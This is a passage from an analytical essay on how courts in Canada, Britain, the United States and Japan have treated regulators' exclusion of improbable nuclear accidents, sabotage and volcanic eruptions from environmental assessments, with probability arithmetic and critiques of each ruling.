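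Phelan added that the assessment was meant to determine whether a project was "likely" to cause significant harm, which is the strongest legal argument for the exclusion. Under the Act, officials had to ask whether significant harm was justified only if they first found it likely, and an estimate of how many people an accident would hurt does not make the accident any likelier. The argument also weakens Russell's reasoning that politicians should weigh improbable catastrophes, because such catastrophes would almost never meet the test Parliament had written. However, the Act separately required consideration of accidents that "may occur", and this requirement would have very little effect if an accident also had to be likely before anyone studied it.

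The CNSC had defended its figure as the modern international threshold for environmental assessments. Phelan traced it to *Basic Safety Principles for Nuclear Power Plants*, a 1999 International Atomic Energy Agency publication about how to make plants safe. A frequency that designers should achieve is not obviously the right one for deciding which accidents may go unexamined, and Phelan did not ask the CNSC to explain why one figure should serve both purposes.

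### A report that put the accident above the line

In *Greenpeace Canada v. Attorney General of Canada* (2016), Justice Gleason wrote for a unanimous Federal Court of Appeal. The objectors argued that the CNSC had misapplied its own cut-off. Greenpeace had found reports that OPG had written for other purposes. The objectors said these showed that an external event could cause an accident in several reactors more often than once in a million years. If so, OPG should have assessed the consequences of such an accident.

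Gleason replied that the objectors had taken the document out of context. OPG had produced it before the environmental study, and it left out the improvements OPG had made or planned after Fukushima. With those improvements, the frequency fell below the cut-off. She held that the CNSC could count the improvements as measures to reduce harm and had arranged to check on them through the licensing process.

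The answer is reasonable, but it means that the accident fell below the probability cut-off partly because of improvements that OPG had not finished. If OPG had failed to complete them, the reason for excluding the accident would no longer have applied. This therefore depended on the licensing stage, even though the court treated the exclusion as complete in itself.

The two accounts of the frequency are also hard to reconcile. OPG said that every accident below the line was several orders of magnitude less frequent than those above it. An accident that started at just over one in a million would need to become at least 100 times rarer to match that description. The improvements may have achieved this, but if they only halved the frequency, the accident would have ended up close to the line, and OPG would have had to explain to the CNSC why it screened it out. Gleason gave no figure for the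 accident's frequency before or after the improvements, so a reader of the judgment cannot tell which happened. She declined to make what she called a "microscopic" re-assessment of the evidence.

### Irrationality and deferral

The objectors also challenged the cut-off. Gleason held that a court must respect the officials' choice of which accidents to study unless the choice is irrational. A cut-off of one in a million a year was not irrational, because it was the accepted norm for such assessments.

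The appeal to accepted practice is partly circular. The CNSC used the figure partly because earlier assessments had used it, and the court upheld the figure because it was the norm. Regulators can now cite that ruling to justify using the figure again.

Finally, the objectors argued that the CNSC had improperly put off part of its job when it told Greenpeace that it would examine the rarer accidents during licensing. Gleason read the remark as an attempt "to assuage Greenpeace's concerns", not as an admission that the assessment should have covered those accidents. Since the CNSC had lawfully left them out, it had no duty to study them during the assessment and so had not put off any required work.

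In the earlier case, over the new reactors, the panel had said openly that OPG should have studied the common-cause accident. Because of that admission, Rennie's warning applied, and the first court ruled against the panel. In the refurbishment case, the CNSC set a numerical cut-off, placed the accident below it and had only to show that the cut-off was rational. The law therefore gives a regulator that is worried about a rare accident a reason not to say so in its environmental report, since saying so increases its legal risk.

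### Hinkley Point C in the English courts

In March 2013 the British energy minister gave consent for two reactors at Hinkley Point in Somerset, across the sea from Ireland. An Taisce, Ireland's national trust, challenged the decision because Britain had not consulted the Irish public first. Under European Union law, which then applied in Britain, a government had to consult another member state if a project was "likely to have significant effects on the environment" there. The minister had concluded that the Hinkley Point project was not likely to have such effects in Ireland.

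The argument about probability drew on Becker's review, which put the chance of a severe accident with a large release of radioactive caesium below one in ten million per reactor per year but did not rule one out. Even if the calculation was right, the chance of such an accident at two reactors running for 60 years could be up to about 12 in a million.

Becker also used a European computer model to estimate the fallout. A release of the size she considered could leave about 1,000 becquerels (radioactive decays per second) of caesium on each square metre across most of Austria, above the 650 at which farming precautions would begin. Austria is much farther from Somerset than Ireland is. She concluded that the official assessment should have included a pessimistic accident scenario.

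The Court of Appeal of England and Wales decided *R (An Taisce) v Secretary of State for Energy and Climate Change* in 2014. An Taisce argued that significant effects were "likely" unless the government could exclude them on objective grounds. The court rejected this test, which it considered would in practice demand zero risk. It held that "likely" required a real risk, which could be well below an even chance but had to be more than a bare possibility. The court found that the minister was entitled to conclude that a nuclear accident at Hinkley Point did not meet this standard.

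The judges accepted that the worse the potential harm, the less probable it needs to be to count as a real risk that requires consultation. This is better than the Canadian approach, which allowed an accident with a probability below one in a million to be left out however severe it was.

On the illustrative sloping line described earlier, a regulator could exclude an accident with a frequency of one in ten million only if it would kill fewer than 10,000 people. The court set no such threshold. It left the minister to weigh the accident's likelihood against its severity, although the official assessment included no worst-case release from which he could have learned how severe the harm might be.

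An Taisce's other main argument was that the minister could not dismiss the risk while Britain's Office for Nuclear Regulation still had matters to resolve. The regulator had approved the reactor's general design in December 2012 but left a list of issues for later. Becker counted 26 about severe accidents and the containment building, and 46 about the probabilistic analysis. The court rejected the argument, reasoning that any large project has gaps at the consent stage and that the minister could rely on an independent regulator with the power to stop the plant from operating if it was not satisfied.

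Russell had accepted a similar argument about accidents confined to Darlington's new reactors, for which the regulator had published the goals a plant would have to meet. Relying on a regulator's later review makes sense for details of the containment. It is less convincing for the probabilistic analysis, because the minister used a low probability to justify not consulting Ireland before the regulator had finished reviewing the calculation behind it.

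### Reasonable decisions and right ones

English judges still consider only whether a decision was lawful, as the Court of Appeal did in *Andrew Boswell, R (on the application of) v The Secretary of State*, a 2025 case about another energy project.

Under this kind of review, opposite decisions can both be lawful. If the Darlington panel had told OPG to study the common-cause accident before the panel finished its report, OPG would have found it very hard to persuade a court that the demand was unreasonable. The CNSC could probably also have defended a cut-off of one in ten million. The judges found that officials could reasonably leave these accidents out, without finding that they should.

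### The treaty committees

Two international agreements address the same issues as the European rule in the Hinkley Point case. The Espoo Convention requires countries to notify other countries when a project may seriously affect them, and the Aarhus Convention gives the public rights to information and participation. Each has a committee that examines complaints against governments. They can find that a country has broken the convention, but they cannot cancel a project's consent.

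The Espoo committee found that Britain had not met its obligation to discuss the effects of a possible accident with the affected public abroad, according to *Britain's failure to consult Irish citizens on nuclear plant breached international law* (2016), a report in the Irish party newspaper Phoblacht. The campaign group Friends of the Irish Environment had made the complaint. SimplySwitch, a British price-comparison site, quoted the committee as recommending that Britain hold discussions with countries that could not exclude a significant impact from Hinkley Point, to agree on whether a notification would still be useful. The committee also recommended that Britain notify potentially affected countries about any future nuclear plant.

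The Aarhus committee adopted its findings on 19 June 2017 (Oireachtas, 2017). The Consultation Institute's *UK censured for failing to abide by Aarhus Convention* quotes the committee's view that authorities must consider how large the effects of a nuclear accident would be "even if the risk of an accident is very small". The committee wanted ministers to create a legal framework to prevent another failure to inform the public. The British government replied that it had cooperated fully with the investigation and had consulted the public extensively before giving consent.

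The committees and the English court differed mainly over how improbable an accident must be before a government need not tell other countries about it. The court required consultation only if there was a real risk. The Espoo recommendations start from whether another country can exclude the harm, which is close to the reading the court had rejected as a demand for zero risk. On the narrow question of whom to notify, the committees have the better argument. Notification costs little compared with a nuclear plant, and it does not oblige the government to refuse consent. Britain loses some time if it notifies another country about an accident that never happens, but if it fails to notify, people who would bear part of the harm lose the chance to comment before the decision. This reasoning would not justify a full study of every conceivable accident, which costs much more.

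Work on the site had begun, and SimplySwitch reports that the Espoo committee also feared further construction could influence the countries that Britain consulted or make the results of any consultation irrelevant. The committee decided to invite Britain to consider stopping work until it knew whether a notification would be useful.

The parties to the Espoo Convention were due to confirm the findings at a meeting in Minsk in June 2017. The meeting ended without endorsing any decision, as EUobserver's *Nuclear accountability curbed by EU politics and industry interests* (2017) reported. Proposed decisions on disputes about nuclear projects in Belarus and Ukraine were not adopted either, so the failure to endorse the findings was not a ruling that Britain had been right.

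The UK government (2017) wrote to Germany the following month. It maintained that it had not breached the convention, but invited comments on the plant's possible effects abroad. Britain had approved the plant more than four years earlier and had already started building it.

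## How have American courts judged the claim that an accident is too remote to assess?

American courts have sometimes been less willing than Canadian ones to let a regulator skip studying the consequences of a rare accident. The main statute, the National Environmental Policy Act (NEPA) of 1969, requires a federal agency to write an environmental impact statement before taking a major action that could significantly affect the environment, such as licensing a reactor. The agency can skip the full statement if a shorter study supports a finding that the effects will not be significant. NEPA only sets a procedure, so an agency that has properly studied a danger may still approve the project.

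Courts apply a "rule of reason" to this duty, under which an agency need not discuss effects that are "remote and speculative". Judges used the phrase in a 1972 case about alternatives to a project and later applied it to accidents. An accident is remote if it is very unlikely, and speculative if nobody can say much about it. In most reactor cases the agency had some estimate of the probability, so the parties argued about remoteness.

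A court can set aside an agency's decision as "arbitrary and capricious", which usually means the agency ignored something important or gave reasons its own record does not support.

### Two reactors near Charlotte

Duke Power wanted to build two reactors on a lake 17 miles from Charlotte, North Carolina. In its impact statement, the AEC dealt briefly with severe (Class 9) accidents. It wrote that their consequences could be severe, but their probability was so small that the environmental risk was extremely low.

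This was based on numbers from a 1957 AEC report. Some of the experts the AEC consulted refused to estimate the likelihood of a major accident numerically. The others gave figures from one in 100,000 to one in a billion a year for each large reactor. For two reactors over 40 years, the chance would be between one in 1,250 and one in 12.5 million. The AEC also estimated that an accident at a reactor about one-seventh the size of each of Duke's could kill up to 3,400 people.

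In *Carolina Environmental Study Group v. United States* (1975), opponents of the licence argued that the risk was real because the damage would be so great, and accused the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) of treating a low probability as a low risk. The D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, held that an agency must consider probability and damage together rather than measure risk by either alone, although an event can be so improbable that it is "almost totally unworthy of consideration". The court upheld the licence because the AEC had acknowledged both factors.

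The principle is sound, but the judges required little of the AEC. The passage they quoted from its statement gave no estimate of the damage around Charlotte. The opponents had not challenged the finding of low probability or the method behind it, so the judges did not have to decide whether a chance that might be as high as one in 1,250 was remote.

In December 1978, three months before the accident at Three Mile Island, the same court ruled in a case about a reactor on an island. As the Environmental Law Reporter (1979) summarised the decision, the NRC, by then the regulator, did not have to consider Class 9 accidents because they were so improbable.

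### An earthquake and an accident in the same week

Pacific Gas & Electric began building the Diablo Canyon plant in California believing that the nearest significant earthquake fault was about 18 to 20 miles away. Oil exploration then revealed one within three miles. The plant's impact statement, which the regulator finished in 1973 and supplemented in 1976, contained no significant discussion of a core melt. In 1980 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission decided that future statements should cover severe accidents, and residents near Diablo Canyon argued that the commission had to add a discussion of such accidents to the plant's existing statement.

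Even the old policy had not covered every plant. NRC's *Item 33 NEPA Review Accident Risks* records long delays to two projects, a breeder reactor and a plan for floating power plants, apparently because the applicants had not realised that the exclusion applied only to a limited range of designs and sites. The Diablo Canyon objectors argued that the fault put their plant outside that range too.

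The objectors lost in the D.C. Circuit's *San Luis Obispo Mothers for Peace v. Nuclear Regulatory Commission* (1984). The majority held that the NRC did not have to add severe accidents to the environmental impact statement if it reasonably believed them highly unlikely. The judges regarded the 1980 policy as a voluntary change that the NRC could limit to new statements. They accepted that a nearby hazard could in principle require special treatment, but the NRC had found that the strengthened plant could withstand earthquakes on the fault, and the objectors had not challenged this finding on appeal. The judges therefore treated the chance of an accident caused by an earthquake as zero.

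The majority's reasoning is weakest on uncertainty. In 1978 a review group had told the NRC that it could not determine whether the accident probabilities in the Reactor Safety Study were too high or too low, and that the study greatly understated its margins of error. The majority reasoned that these findings did not show severe accidents to be likely. But the NRC was claiming that such accidents were unlikely, and the findings did not support that claim either. A federal regulation would have required a worst-case analysis where the probability was uncertain, but it took effect in 1979, after the plant's statement was complete.

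The full court then reheard one part of the case and ruled for the NRC by five votes to four in the D.C. Circuit's *San Luis Obispo Mothers for Peace v. United States Nuclear Regulatory Commission* (1986). This part concerned the right to a hearing under the Atomic Energy Act, so it is not a ruling on NEPA, but the judges did the arithmetic of remoteness more fully than in any of the NEPA cases. The objectors wanted a hearing on how an earthquake would hamper the emergency response to an accident that happened at the same time but had a different cause. Judge Bork, writing for the majority, calculated the chance as follows:

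1. An accident that requires people to shelter or leave has a frequency of one in 100,000 a year.
2. An earthquake strong enough to matter has a frequency of at most one in 275 a year.
3. The chance that both happen in the same year, at some point in 40 years of operation, is 40 ÷ (100,000 × 275), or one in 687,500.
4. The chance that both happen in the same week is 52 times smaller, or about one in 36 million.

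Even for an earthquake of any size, whose yearly probability the majority put at one in 50, the chance was only one in 6.5 million. Bork compared the danger to that of a meteorite striking the plant, which the objectors agreed the NRC could ignore.

The calculation is correct for two unrelated events. But the obvious danger near a fault is an earthquake that causes the accident and might also block the roads. The majority again set the chance of such an accident at zero because nobody had contested the plant's design on appeal. Even a small chance would change the answer. The majority cited an NRC estimate that an earthquake as strong as the largest a plant must withstand comes once in 1,000 to 10,000 years. If it comes once in 10,000 years and one such earthquake in 1,000 defeats the plant's defences, the chance of an accident caused by an earthquake is one in 250,000 over 40 years, about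 143 times the chance of the coincidence.

The NRC argued that extra planning would do little good in the worst of these cases, when an earthquake wrecked both the plant and its surroundings. Judge Wald, who wrote the 1986 dissent, had argued in 1984 that it was arbitrary to make no explicit provision for earthquakes at a plant three miles from a major active fault.

### Limerick and the missing finding

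The Limerick plant is 25 miles from Philadelphia. The 1980 policy applied when the NRC reviewed the plant's operating licence, so the impact statement contained a long analysis of severe accidents. It did not cover design changes that would reduce the harm from such an accident, such as a vent that filters the gases leaving the containment building. In a general policy statement in 1985, the NRC had concluded that existing plants posed "no undue risk" and had excluded such changes from individual licensing cases.

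In *Limerick Ecology Action, Inc. v. Nuclear Regulatory Commission* (1989), a citizens' group went to the Third Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers Pennsylvania, to challenge the NRC's failure to study ways to reduce the harm from severe accidents. The NRC's lawyers argued, among other things, that it had no duty to do so because such accidents were remote and speculative.

Judge Becker, writing for the court, accepted the rule but found that the NRC had never applied it. Neither the commissioners nor their appeal board had based the decision on a finding that severe accidents were remote, and the agency's lawyers could not make that finding for them. The NRC's staff had found only that the risk at Limerick was small and comparable to the risk at other reactors, which does not establish that an accident is too remote to consider.

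Becker also doubted that the NRC could have made such a finding. The agency had spent $50 million studying severe accidents, and the plant's owner had spent tens of millions of dollars on safety measures for such accidents. The NRC had also based its own emergency planning rules on the assumption that a serious accident might occur. When the NRC declined to review the appeal board's decision, Commissioner Asselstine dissented, citing an NRC estimate of a 50-50 chance of an accident at least as severe as Three Mile Island within 20 years.

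The research budget is the weaker part of this argument. An agency may study an accident to find out how rare it is, and if courts treat that research as an admission that the accident is not remote, agencies have a reason to do less of it. The money spent at the plant is better evidence. If an accident is likely enough to justify paying for one safety measure, the NRC can hardly call it too unlikely to consider whether a filter would also be worth the cost.

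The court also objected that the NRC had used one policy for every plant. The harm from an accident depends largely on how many people live nearby, and the policy statement did not account for this. The NRC expected about seven million people to live within 50 miles of Limerick by 2000.

The court sent the question of design changes back to the NRC. It did not tell the NRC to install a filter or refuse the licence. It also let the NRC ignore economic losses that arose more than a year after an accident, which the licensing board had called remote and speculative. Becker thought one year "surprisingly short" but accepted that later losses would depend on a clean-up nobody could predict. (The group lost a separate argument about sabotage.)

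### The search for a number

In late 1990 the NRC's commissioners asked their staff to explore possible definitions of "remote and speculative". Taylor (1991), the NRC's executive director for operations, replied in *Severe Accident Mitigation Design Alternatives for Certified Standard Designs* that the staff would look for a definition while reviewing a new General Electric reactor, and that the definition should apply to environmental reviews of all standard designs. He proposed no figure. It is unclear whether the staff ever settled on one, and the judges in the later court decisions on spent fuel did not cite any.

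Taylor's paper also shows that the study Limerick's opponents wanted was practical. The NRC published its review of design changes for Limerick in August 1989, six months after the judgment. Well before the case, its staff had compared the costs and benefits of more than 70 possible improvements to another standard reactor.

### Fires in spent-fuel pools

Used reactor fuel stays hot, so operators keep it in deep pools of water. If a pool drains and exposes the fuel to air, the fuel can catch fire. In 1996 the NRC found that storage in pools had only a small environmental impact, and Massachusetts and California later asked it to reconsider. It refused, citing extra cooling measures it had ordered at every plant and studies that found the risk of a fire was low.

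In *New York v. Nuclear Regulatory Commission* (2009), the Second Circuit rejected the states' challenge to the NRC's refusal to change a rule. Courts overturn such refusals only in "the rarest and most compelling of circumstances", so the judges needed to see only that the NRC had considered the relevant studies. The ruling is therefore poor evidence that a low probability is enough by itself to satisfy NEPA.

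That question came up after the NRC extended the period for which it considered storing spent fuel in pools safe, from 30 to 60 years after a plant's licence expires. It decided that pool fires were too unlikely to have a significant impact and did not examine their consequences. New York and other states sued, arguing that the NRC had to write a full environmental impact statement unless the risk was remote and speculative. The NRC answered that it had studied the probability thoroughly and found it so low that the consequences could not outweigh it.

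In the D.C. Circuit's *State of New York v. Nuclear Regulatory Commission* (2012), Chief Judge Sentelle disagreed with both parties. An agency can skip assessing an accident's consequences only if the harm is so remote and speculative that its "effective probability" is zero. Otherwise it must "put the weights on both sides of the scale" by assessing both probability and consequences. It may then conclude that the expected harm is insignificant and that no full environmental impact statement is necessary. The court was right to require both, because the NRC could not know that the low probability offset the consequences without at least an upper limit on the harm.

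The court faulted two other predictions for related reasons. The NRC had found "reasonable assurance" that a permanent burial site would be available when necessary, but had not shown that the chance of having none was remote. It had also concluded that future leaks from the pools would be harmless, based on its own inspections and the fact that past leaks had been harmless. Sentelle wrote that this amounted to saying leaks would not occur because the NRC was "on duty". The court threw out the rule.

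The NRC then wrote a full impact statement covering all plants. It discussed the probability and consequences of fires, and its conclusion again allowed licensing to go ahead. The D.C. Circuit upheld the statement in *State of New York v. U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission* (2016), in an opinion by the same judge. The statement did not model the worst case. Its earthquake data covered about 70 per cent of reactor sites, and the denser of its two model sites had 860 people per square mile, so an accident could do more harm at the most crowded tenth of sites. The judges accepted this because an analysis has to be "thorough and comprehensive", not perfect. Opponents could also ask the NRC to waive the general findings for an unusual plant.

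The judges were more lenient about another assumption, that somebody will look after the spent fuel for ever. The NRC acknowledged that a loss of control would be catastrophic but called it remote, because a government was unlikely to abandon such visible sites. It gave no probability in the passages the court relied on. Even a small yearly chance can make a loss of control likely over such long periods. If the chance were one in 10,000 a year, the chance of losing control at least once in 10,000 years would be 63 per cent.

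### A margin of 120

NEPA originally required a statement on "the environmental impact" of an action. Congress amended it in 2023 to refer to "reasonably foreseeable" effects, but this made little difference for accidents because courts had read the original text that way since at least 1975.

The Supreme Court's 2025 decision in *Seven County Infrastructure Coalition v. Eagle County*, about a railway in Utah, matters more. The Court told judges to defer substantially to agencies when somebody claims an impact statement is inadequate. Agencies choose how widely and how deeply to study a project's effects, and judges should not "micromanage" those choices if they fall within "a broad zone of reasonableness".

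On 21 July 2026 the federal appeals court in Washington applied this to severe reactor accidents in *Beyond Nuclear, Inc. v. U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission*. The NRC had revised its general impact statement for licence renewals in 2024 and classed the impact of severe accidents as "small" at every plant, meaning that the consequences were small once multiplied by their probability. Two environmental groups, Beyond Nuclear and the Sierra Club, argued that the agency had neglected ageing parts and the effect of climate change on storms and floods. The court rejected their challenge.

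The NRC started from cautious upper estimates it had made in 1996, which it already considered small. Newer data from individual plants gave results about 120 times lower on average, even after the NRC added hazards such as earthquakes that it had not quantified before. The NRC called this a decrease of more than 10,000 per cent, but a 120-fold fall is a decrease of about 99 per cent. Judge Garcia, who wrote the opinion, stressed that the estimated risk would have to rise more than a hundredfold to put the finding in doubt, and that the groups did not dispute this.

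The NRC had assumed that ageing parts would keep failing at a constant rate because its maintenance and inspection rules would hold the rate down. This resembles the "on duty" argument of 2012. Garcia answered that the NRC had now used its supervision to support a forward-looking study of accidents, whereas in 2012 it had used supervision in place of one. The NRC had also found that wind and floods usually added much less to the risk than earthquakes and fires, and that the margin could absorb the uncertainty about climate change. Nobody had estimated that climate change could use up much of that margin.

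The margin is large enough to cover moderate errors. If ageing doubled the failure probability of each of three safeguards in the same accident sequence, that sequence would become eight times as frequent, which is well within a factor of 120. The margin offers less protection against a serious flaw in the analysis. In the earlier example, a 1 per cent chance of such a flaw raised the calculated frequency a hundredfold, which would use up nearly all of the margin. The figure of 120 is also an average, so some plants may have a much smaller margin. The NRC wrote that wind and floods contribute less than earthquakes and fires "generally, but not always".

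For a plant like that, the court pointed to the waiver, which requires an opponent to show special circumstances that make the general finding unsuitable for that plant. Applicants must also report significant new information, and the NRC plans to revisit the general statement every ten years. Plants that have already studied measures to reduce the harm from severe accidents, of the kind at issue in Limerick, do not have to repeat the study. These procedures may change, because the president's order for a wholesale revision of the NRC's regulations also covers its environmental rules.

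*Seven County* probably did not decide the outcome, because the NRC had considered both probability and consequences and nobody contested its margin. But the decision limits how much detail a court can demand, so an agency that has examined the consequences of a possible accident in some form now has more freedom to decide how detailed its analysis should be. An agency that ignores those consequences can still lose, because Garcia distinguished the 2012 ruling and did not reject it.

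### What an exclusion needs

Under NEPA, an agency may leave out an accident's consequences only if the agency itself found, before it acted, that the accident's probability is effectively zero, and its record supports that finding. If it found only that the accident is unlikely, it must also weigh the harm. It can do this for all plants together if the risk is much the same at each, and it may conclude that the expected harm is small. The 1984 Diablo Canyon decision does not fit this rule well, because the NRC had called severe accidents highly improbable without discussing their effects in detail. An agency that tried the same today would have to overcome the 2012 ruling.

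The record also depends on what opponents submit. In the Charlotte case, both Diablo Canyon decisions and the 2026 case, opponents did not challenge the agency's central finding about probability or its margin, and the judges relied on that finding. To defeat an exclusion, opponents need evidence against the agency's number, and preferably an estimate of their own.

No court in these cases said how low a probability must be to count as zero. The probability of the coincidence at Diablo Canyon works out at about one in 1.4 billion a year, which most people would accept as zero. The Darlington cut-off of one in a million a year is about 1,400 times higher and much harder to describe that way. An American regulator that used the Canadian cut-off would probably have to add at least a rough estimate of the harm.

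## What have courts done when the probability could not be calculated?

A regulator needs to know how often an accident is expected to happen before it can compare that accident with a cut-off. Analysts estimate how often pumps and pipes fail from records of past failures. They have no such records for an experiment nobody has tried, and very few for an attack on a reactor or an eruption larger than any in written history. Courts have disagreed about what a regulator should do in these cases.

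The probability of a deliberate attack is especially hard to calculate. An attacker who finds one door reinforced can try another, whereas a pump does not fail more often because its owner has protected something else. Multiplying probabilities along a chain of failures also doesn't work, because someone who wants to disable a pump and its backup will attack both.

### Sabotage at Limerick

The impact statement for the Limerick plant left out sabotage. The NRC's staff wrote that analysing it was beyond the state of the art in probabilistic risk assessment, but they judged that any extra risk fell within the uncertainties for the accidents they had studied. The citizens' group that won its 1989 case over design changes also challenged this omission, but the Third Circuit ruled against it on that point by two votes to one.

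The majority held that the group bore the burden of proof and should have proposed a meaningful way to analyse sabotage. The group had relied partly on an expert who counted at least 11 acts of sabotage by insiders between 1971 and 1981. The NRC's boards thought this evidence insufficient, and the majority deferred to them.

Eleven acts in a decade is about one a year for the whole industry. To estimate the frequency of core damage from that count, an analyst would also need the probability that a saboteur succeeds. But the group's failure to find a method was not evidence that sabotage was rare. The majority accepted that an agency cannot escape its duty merely by asserting that a risk is unquantifiable, but in practice a local group without access to security plans would struggle to prove the agency wrong.

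Judge Scirica, who dissented, could find no statute, regulation or precedent that let the NRC ignore a risk because the agency could not quantify it. He read the usual exemption for "remote and highly speculative" effects as setting two separate conditions, so a risk that was hard to measure, and perhaps speculative for that reason, still had to be remote to be exempt. The NRC had never found sabotage remote, and it required every plant to have a plan against sabotage. He would have made the NRC prove that it could not do the analysis. He also cited a clause of NEPA that requires agencies to develop ways of considering environmental values they cannot yet quantify.

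### Terrorism at Diablo Canyon and Oyster Creek

After the attacks of 11 September 2001, the NRC settled on four reasons for leaving terrorism out of environmental reviews, which it set out most fully in the Private Fuel Storage case. It used them again when Pacific Gas & Electric applied to store up to 140 casks of spent fuel at Diablo Canyon. The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, rejected all four in *San Luis Obispo Mothers for Peace v. Nuclear Regulatory Commission* (2006).

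| The NRC's reason | The court's answer |
|---|---|
| An attack is too far removed from the decision to grant a licence | The NRC gave no factual support for this, and was reviewing its security "top to bottom" against the same threat |
| Nobody can determine the risk | Analysts can study likely weapons, weak points and releases without a probability |
| NEPA does not require a worst-case analysis | True, but the objectors wanted the range of likely effects of an attack, not the most extreme |
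| A public process would expose secrets | The NRC can withhold sensitive results and still do the study and hear the public's evidence |

Since 1977 the NRC had required plants to prepare for an attack by a specified number of people with specified weapons. It could therefore use such scenarios to estimate how much radioactive material an attack would release, without knowing how often anyone would attempt one. The judges quoted Scirica's dissent and, like him, expected the agency to justify the exclusion.

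The judges did not order a full impact statement or tell the NRC what to conclude. The NRC's staff then did the study and found that even the most severe plausible attack would probably give the nearest resident a dose below 5 rem, the NRC's limit for design-basis accidents at this kind of storage site. The Ninth Circuit accepted this in 2011. The NRC had called such an analysis meaningless, but its staff was able to do one, although outsiders could not check the secret parts.

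The court was less convincing when it treated the security review as evidence that attacks were not remote. This argument, like the Limerick court's argument about the NRC's research budget, gives an agency a reason to be less careful.

Three years later, the Third Circuit disagreed with the Ninth in *New Jersey Department of Environmental Protection v. Nuclear Regulatory Commission* (2009). The state wanted the NRC to study an aircraft attack on the Oyster Creek plant before extending the plant's licence by 20 years. The court declined to require this for two independent reasons.

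The judges first held that NEPA covers only effects with a "reasonably close causal relationship" to the agency's decision. An aircraft attack would require both a crime and a failure by the agencies that protect the airspace, which the NRC does not control. They compared the NRC to the makers of the fertiliser used to bomb the World Trade Center in 1993. The same court had held that those makers were not responsible for the bombing.

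This comparison suits a lawsuit about blame better than a study meant to inform a decision. The NRC does not control earthquakes either, but it studies what they could do to a reactor. It also decides whether a plant's equipment can withstand an accident, which affects how much harm follows from either a crime or a broken pipe.

The second reason was that the NRC had already covered the subject. In its general statement for licence renewals, the NRC called the risk from sabotage small, though impossible to quantify accurately, and predicted that the damage would be no worse than in a severe accident that began inside the plant. As at Limerick, the burden was on the challenger, and New Jersey had neither offered evidence against this assessment nor shown that the NRC could do a more meaningful analysis.

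Using a known accident to represent an unknown one is a sensible way to estimate the harm, but it does not establish that the risk is small, because risk also depends on frequency. If severe accidents happen once in a million years and equally harmful attacks happen once in 10,000 years, the attacks add 100 times as much risk. The NRC had no frequency for attacks, so it based its judgment that the risk was "small" on its confidence in security measures.

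The Supreme Court had declined to review the 2006 ruling, and the two courts' positions still conflict. Legal Planet's *NEPA and terrorism* pointed out the conflict soon after the second decision. The NRC chose to follow the Ninth Circuit only in the states that court covers. The Department of Energy, by contrast, told its staff in December 2006 to consider deliberate attacks in their environmental documents. When it did so for Yucca Mountain, the Nuclear Energy Institute objected and sent the licensing boards a copy of the New Jersey ruling in support.

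### A volcano nobody could forecast

In Japan, residents can ask a court to stop a reactor because it endangers their lives and health. In the cases about the Ikata plant, the operator, Shikoku Electric Power, had to show that there was no concrete danger. It could do this by showing that the safety standards were reasonable and that the Nuclear Regulation Authority (NRA) had reasonably found that the plant met them. If that failed, the operator could still try to prove in another way that there was no danger.

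Ikata is about 130 kilometres from Mount Aso, a volcano that erupted on an enormous scale about 90,000 years ago. Hot gas and rock from that eruption travelled up to 160 kilometres, and no reactor could withstand such a flow. The NRA's guide therefore set out a sequence of questions for volcanoes within 160 kilometres:

1. Is the chance of an eruption during the plant's operating life, normally 40 years, sufficiently small?
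2. If not, how large could the eruption be? If nobody can tell, the operator must assume the volcano's largest past eruption.
3. Could a flow from that eruption reach the plant? If the operator cannot show that the chance is sufficiently small, the site is unsuitable.

The NRA had accepted the operator's answer to the first question, that Aso was in a quiet phase. In December 2017 the Hiroshima High Court found the NRA's acceptance unreasonable and ordered the reactor to stay shut until 30 September 2018. The operator's account, *Report from Shikoku EPCO* (2018), explains that the judges did not think volcanology could establish that the chance was small enough. After rejecting the NRA's finding, they presumed a concrete danger, which the operator failed to disprove. *Hiroshima High Court's ruling suspends operations at Ikata Nuclear Power Plant* (2018), by the anti-nuclear group CNIC, records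 that no Japanese high court had stopped a nuclear plant before.

The operator objected, and the Hiroshima High Court cancelled its own order in September 2018. The operator had argued that there was a "low possibility" of a large eruption while the reactor was running (The Japan Times, 2018). The court did not accept that anyone could know this, and it again found the guide unreasonable because the guide assumed that experts could predict the time and size of an eruption well in advance. Measurements of the ground's movement cannot determine how much magma lies below, and some models suggest that a partly solid magma chamber could become ready to erupt within months or decades.

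The operator also argued that the ancient flow had never reached Ikata. The company had found no deposits there, and its computer simulation suggested that the terrain would have blocked the flow. The judges replied that deposits could have eroded over 90,000 years, and that the simulation suited small flows from collapsing lava domes, not an eruption of this kind. If they had applied the guide in full, they would have found the site unsuitable.

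The judges instead asked how much natural risk Japanese society accepts. According to one account in the evidence, a repeat of the ancient eruption would kill more than 10 million people and cover the whole country in at least 15 centimetres of ash. Yet apart from the volcano guide, no law required anyone to plan for it, the government had no specific measures against it, and most people did not seem concerned. The judges inferred that society tolerates the risk, so a reactor's operator could ignore such an eruption unless there were reasonable grounds to expect one while the plant was running.

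Under this reasoning, the inability to forecast an eruption counts against the residents, after it had counted against the operator. If nobody can forecast the eruption, nobody can supply the grounds that the court asked for. The lack of public protest is also weak evidence of consent, because few people will have considered the question and because people can do far more about where a reactor is built than about a volcano.

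The judges also did not address the difference between forecasting an eruption and estimating how often eruptions occur. Experts could not say when Aso would erupt, but there was evidence that eruptions of the largest class occur about once every 10,000 years across Japan. Aso has had one eruption of that size in about 90,000 years, which gives a crude frequency of 11 in a million a year. Even if only one in ten of those eruptions sent a flow as far as Ikata, the frequency would be 1.1 in a million a year, slightly above the Darlington cut-off. The residents pointed out that the NRA considered fires from aircraft crashes with frequencies as low as one in ten million a year.

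A better defence of the 2018 result would be that closing the reactor would save few people if the eruption had already killed everyone nearby. The judges came close to this argument when they wrote that such an eruption could destroy the state. But the argument depends on an estimate of how much extra harm the reactor would do to survivors, and the court did not rely on one.

Later rulings have mostly favoured the operators. In January 2020, *The Japan Times* reported a second injunction against the same reactor, based partly on volcanic risk, though the lower court had thought a big eruption in the plant's lifetime improbable. The Hiroshima High Court cancelled that order too, in 2021. According to NucNet, the Fukuoka High Court refused in August 2025 to overturn the approval of the Sendai plant, in a case where residents had attacked the same guide. *Court Rejects Bid to Halt Western Japan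 N-Reactor* (Jiji Press) reports that another court dismissed a suit by 162 people against Ikata in February 2026, finding no concrete danger to them.

### Engineered bacteria

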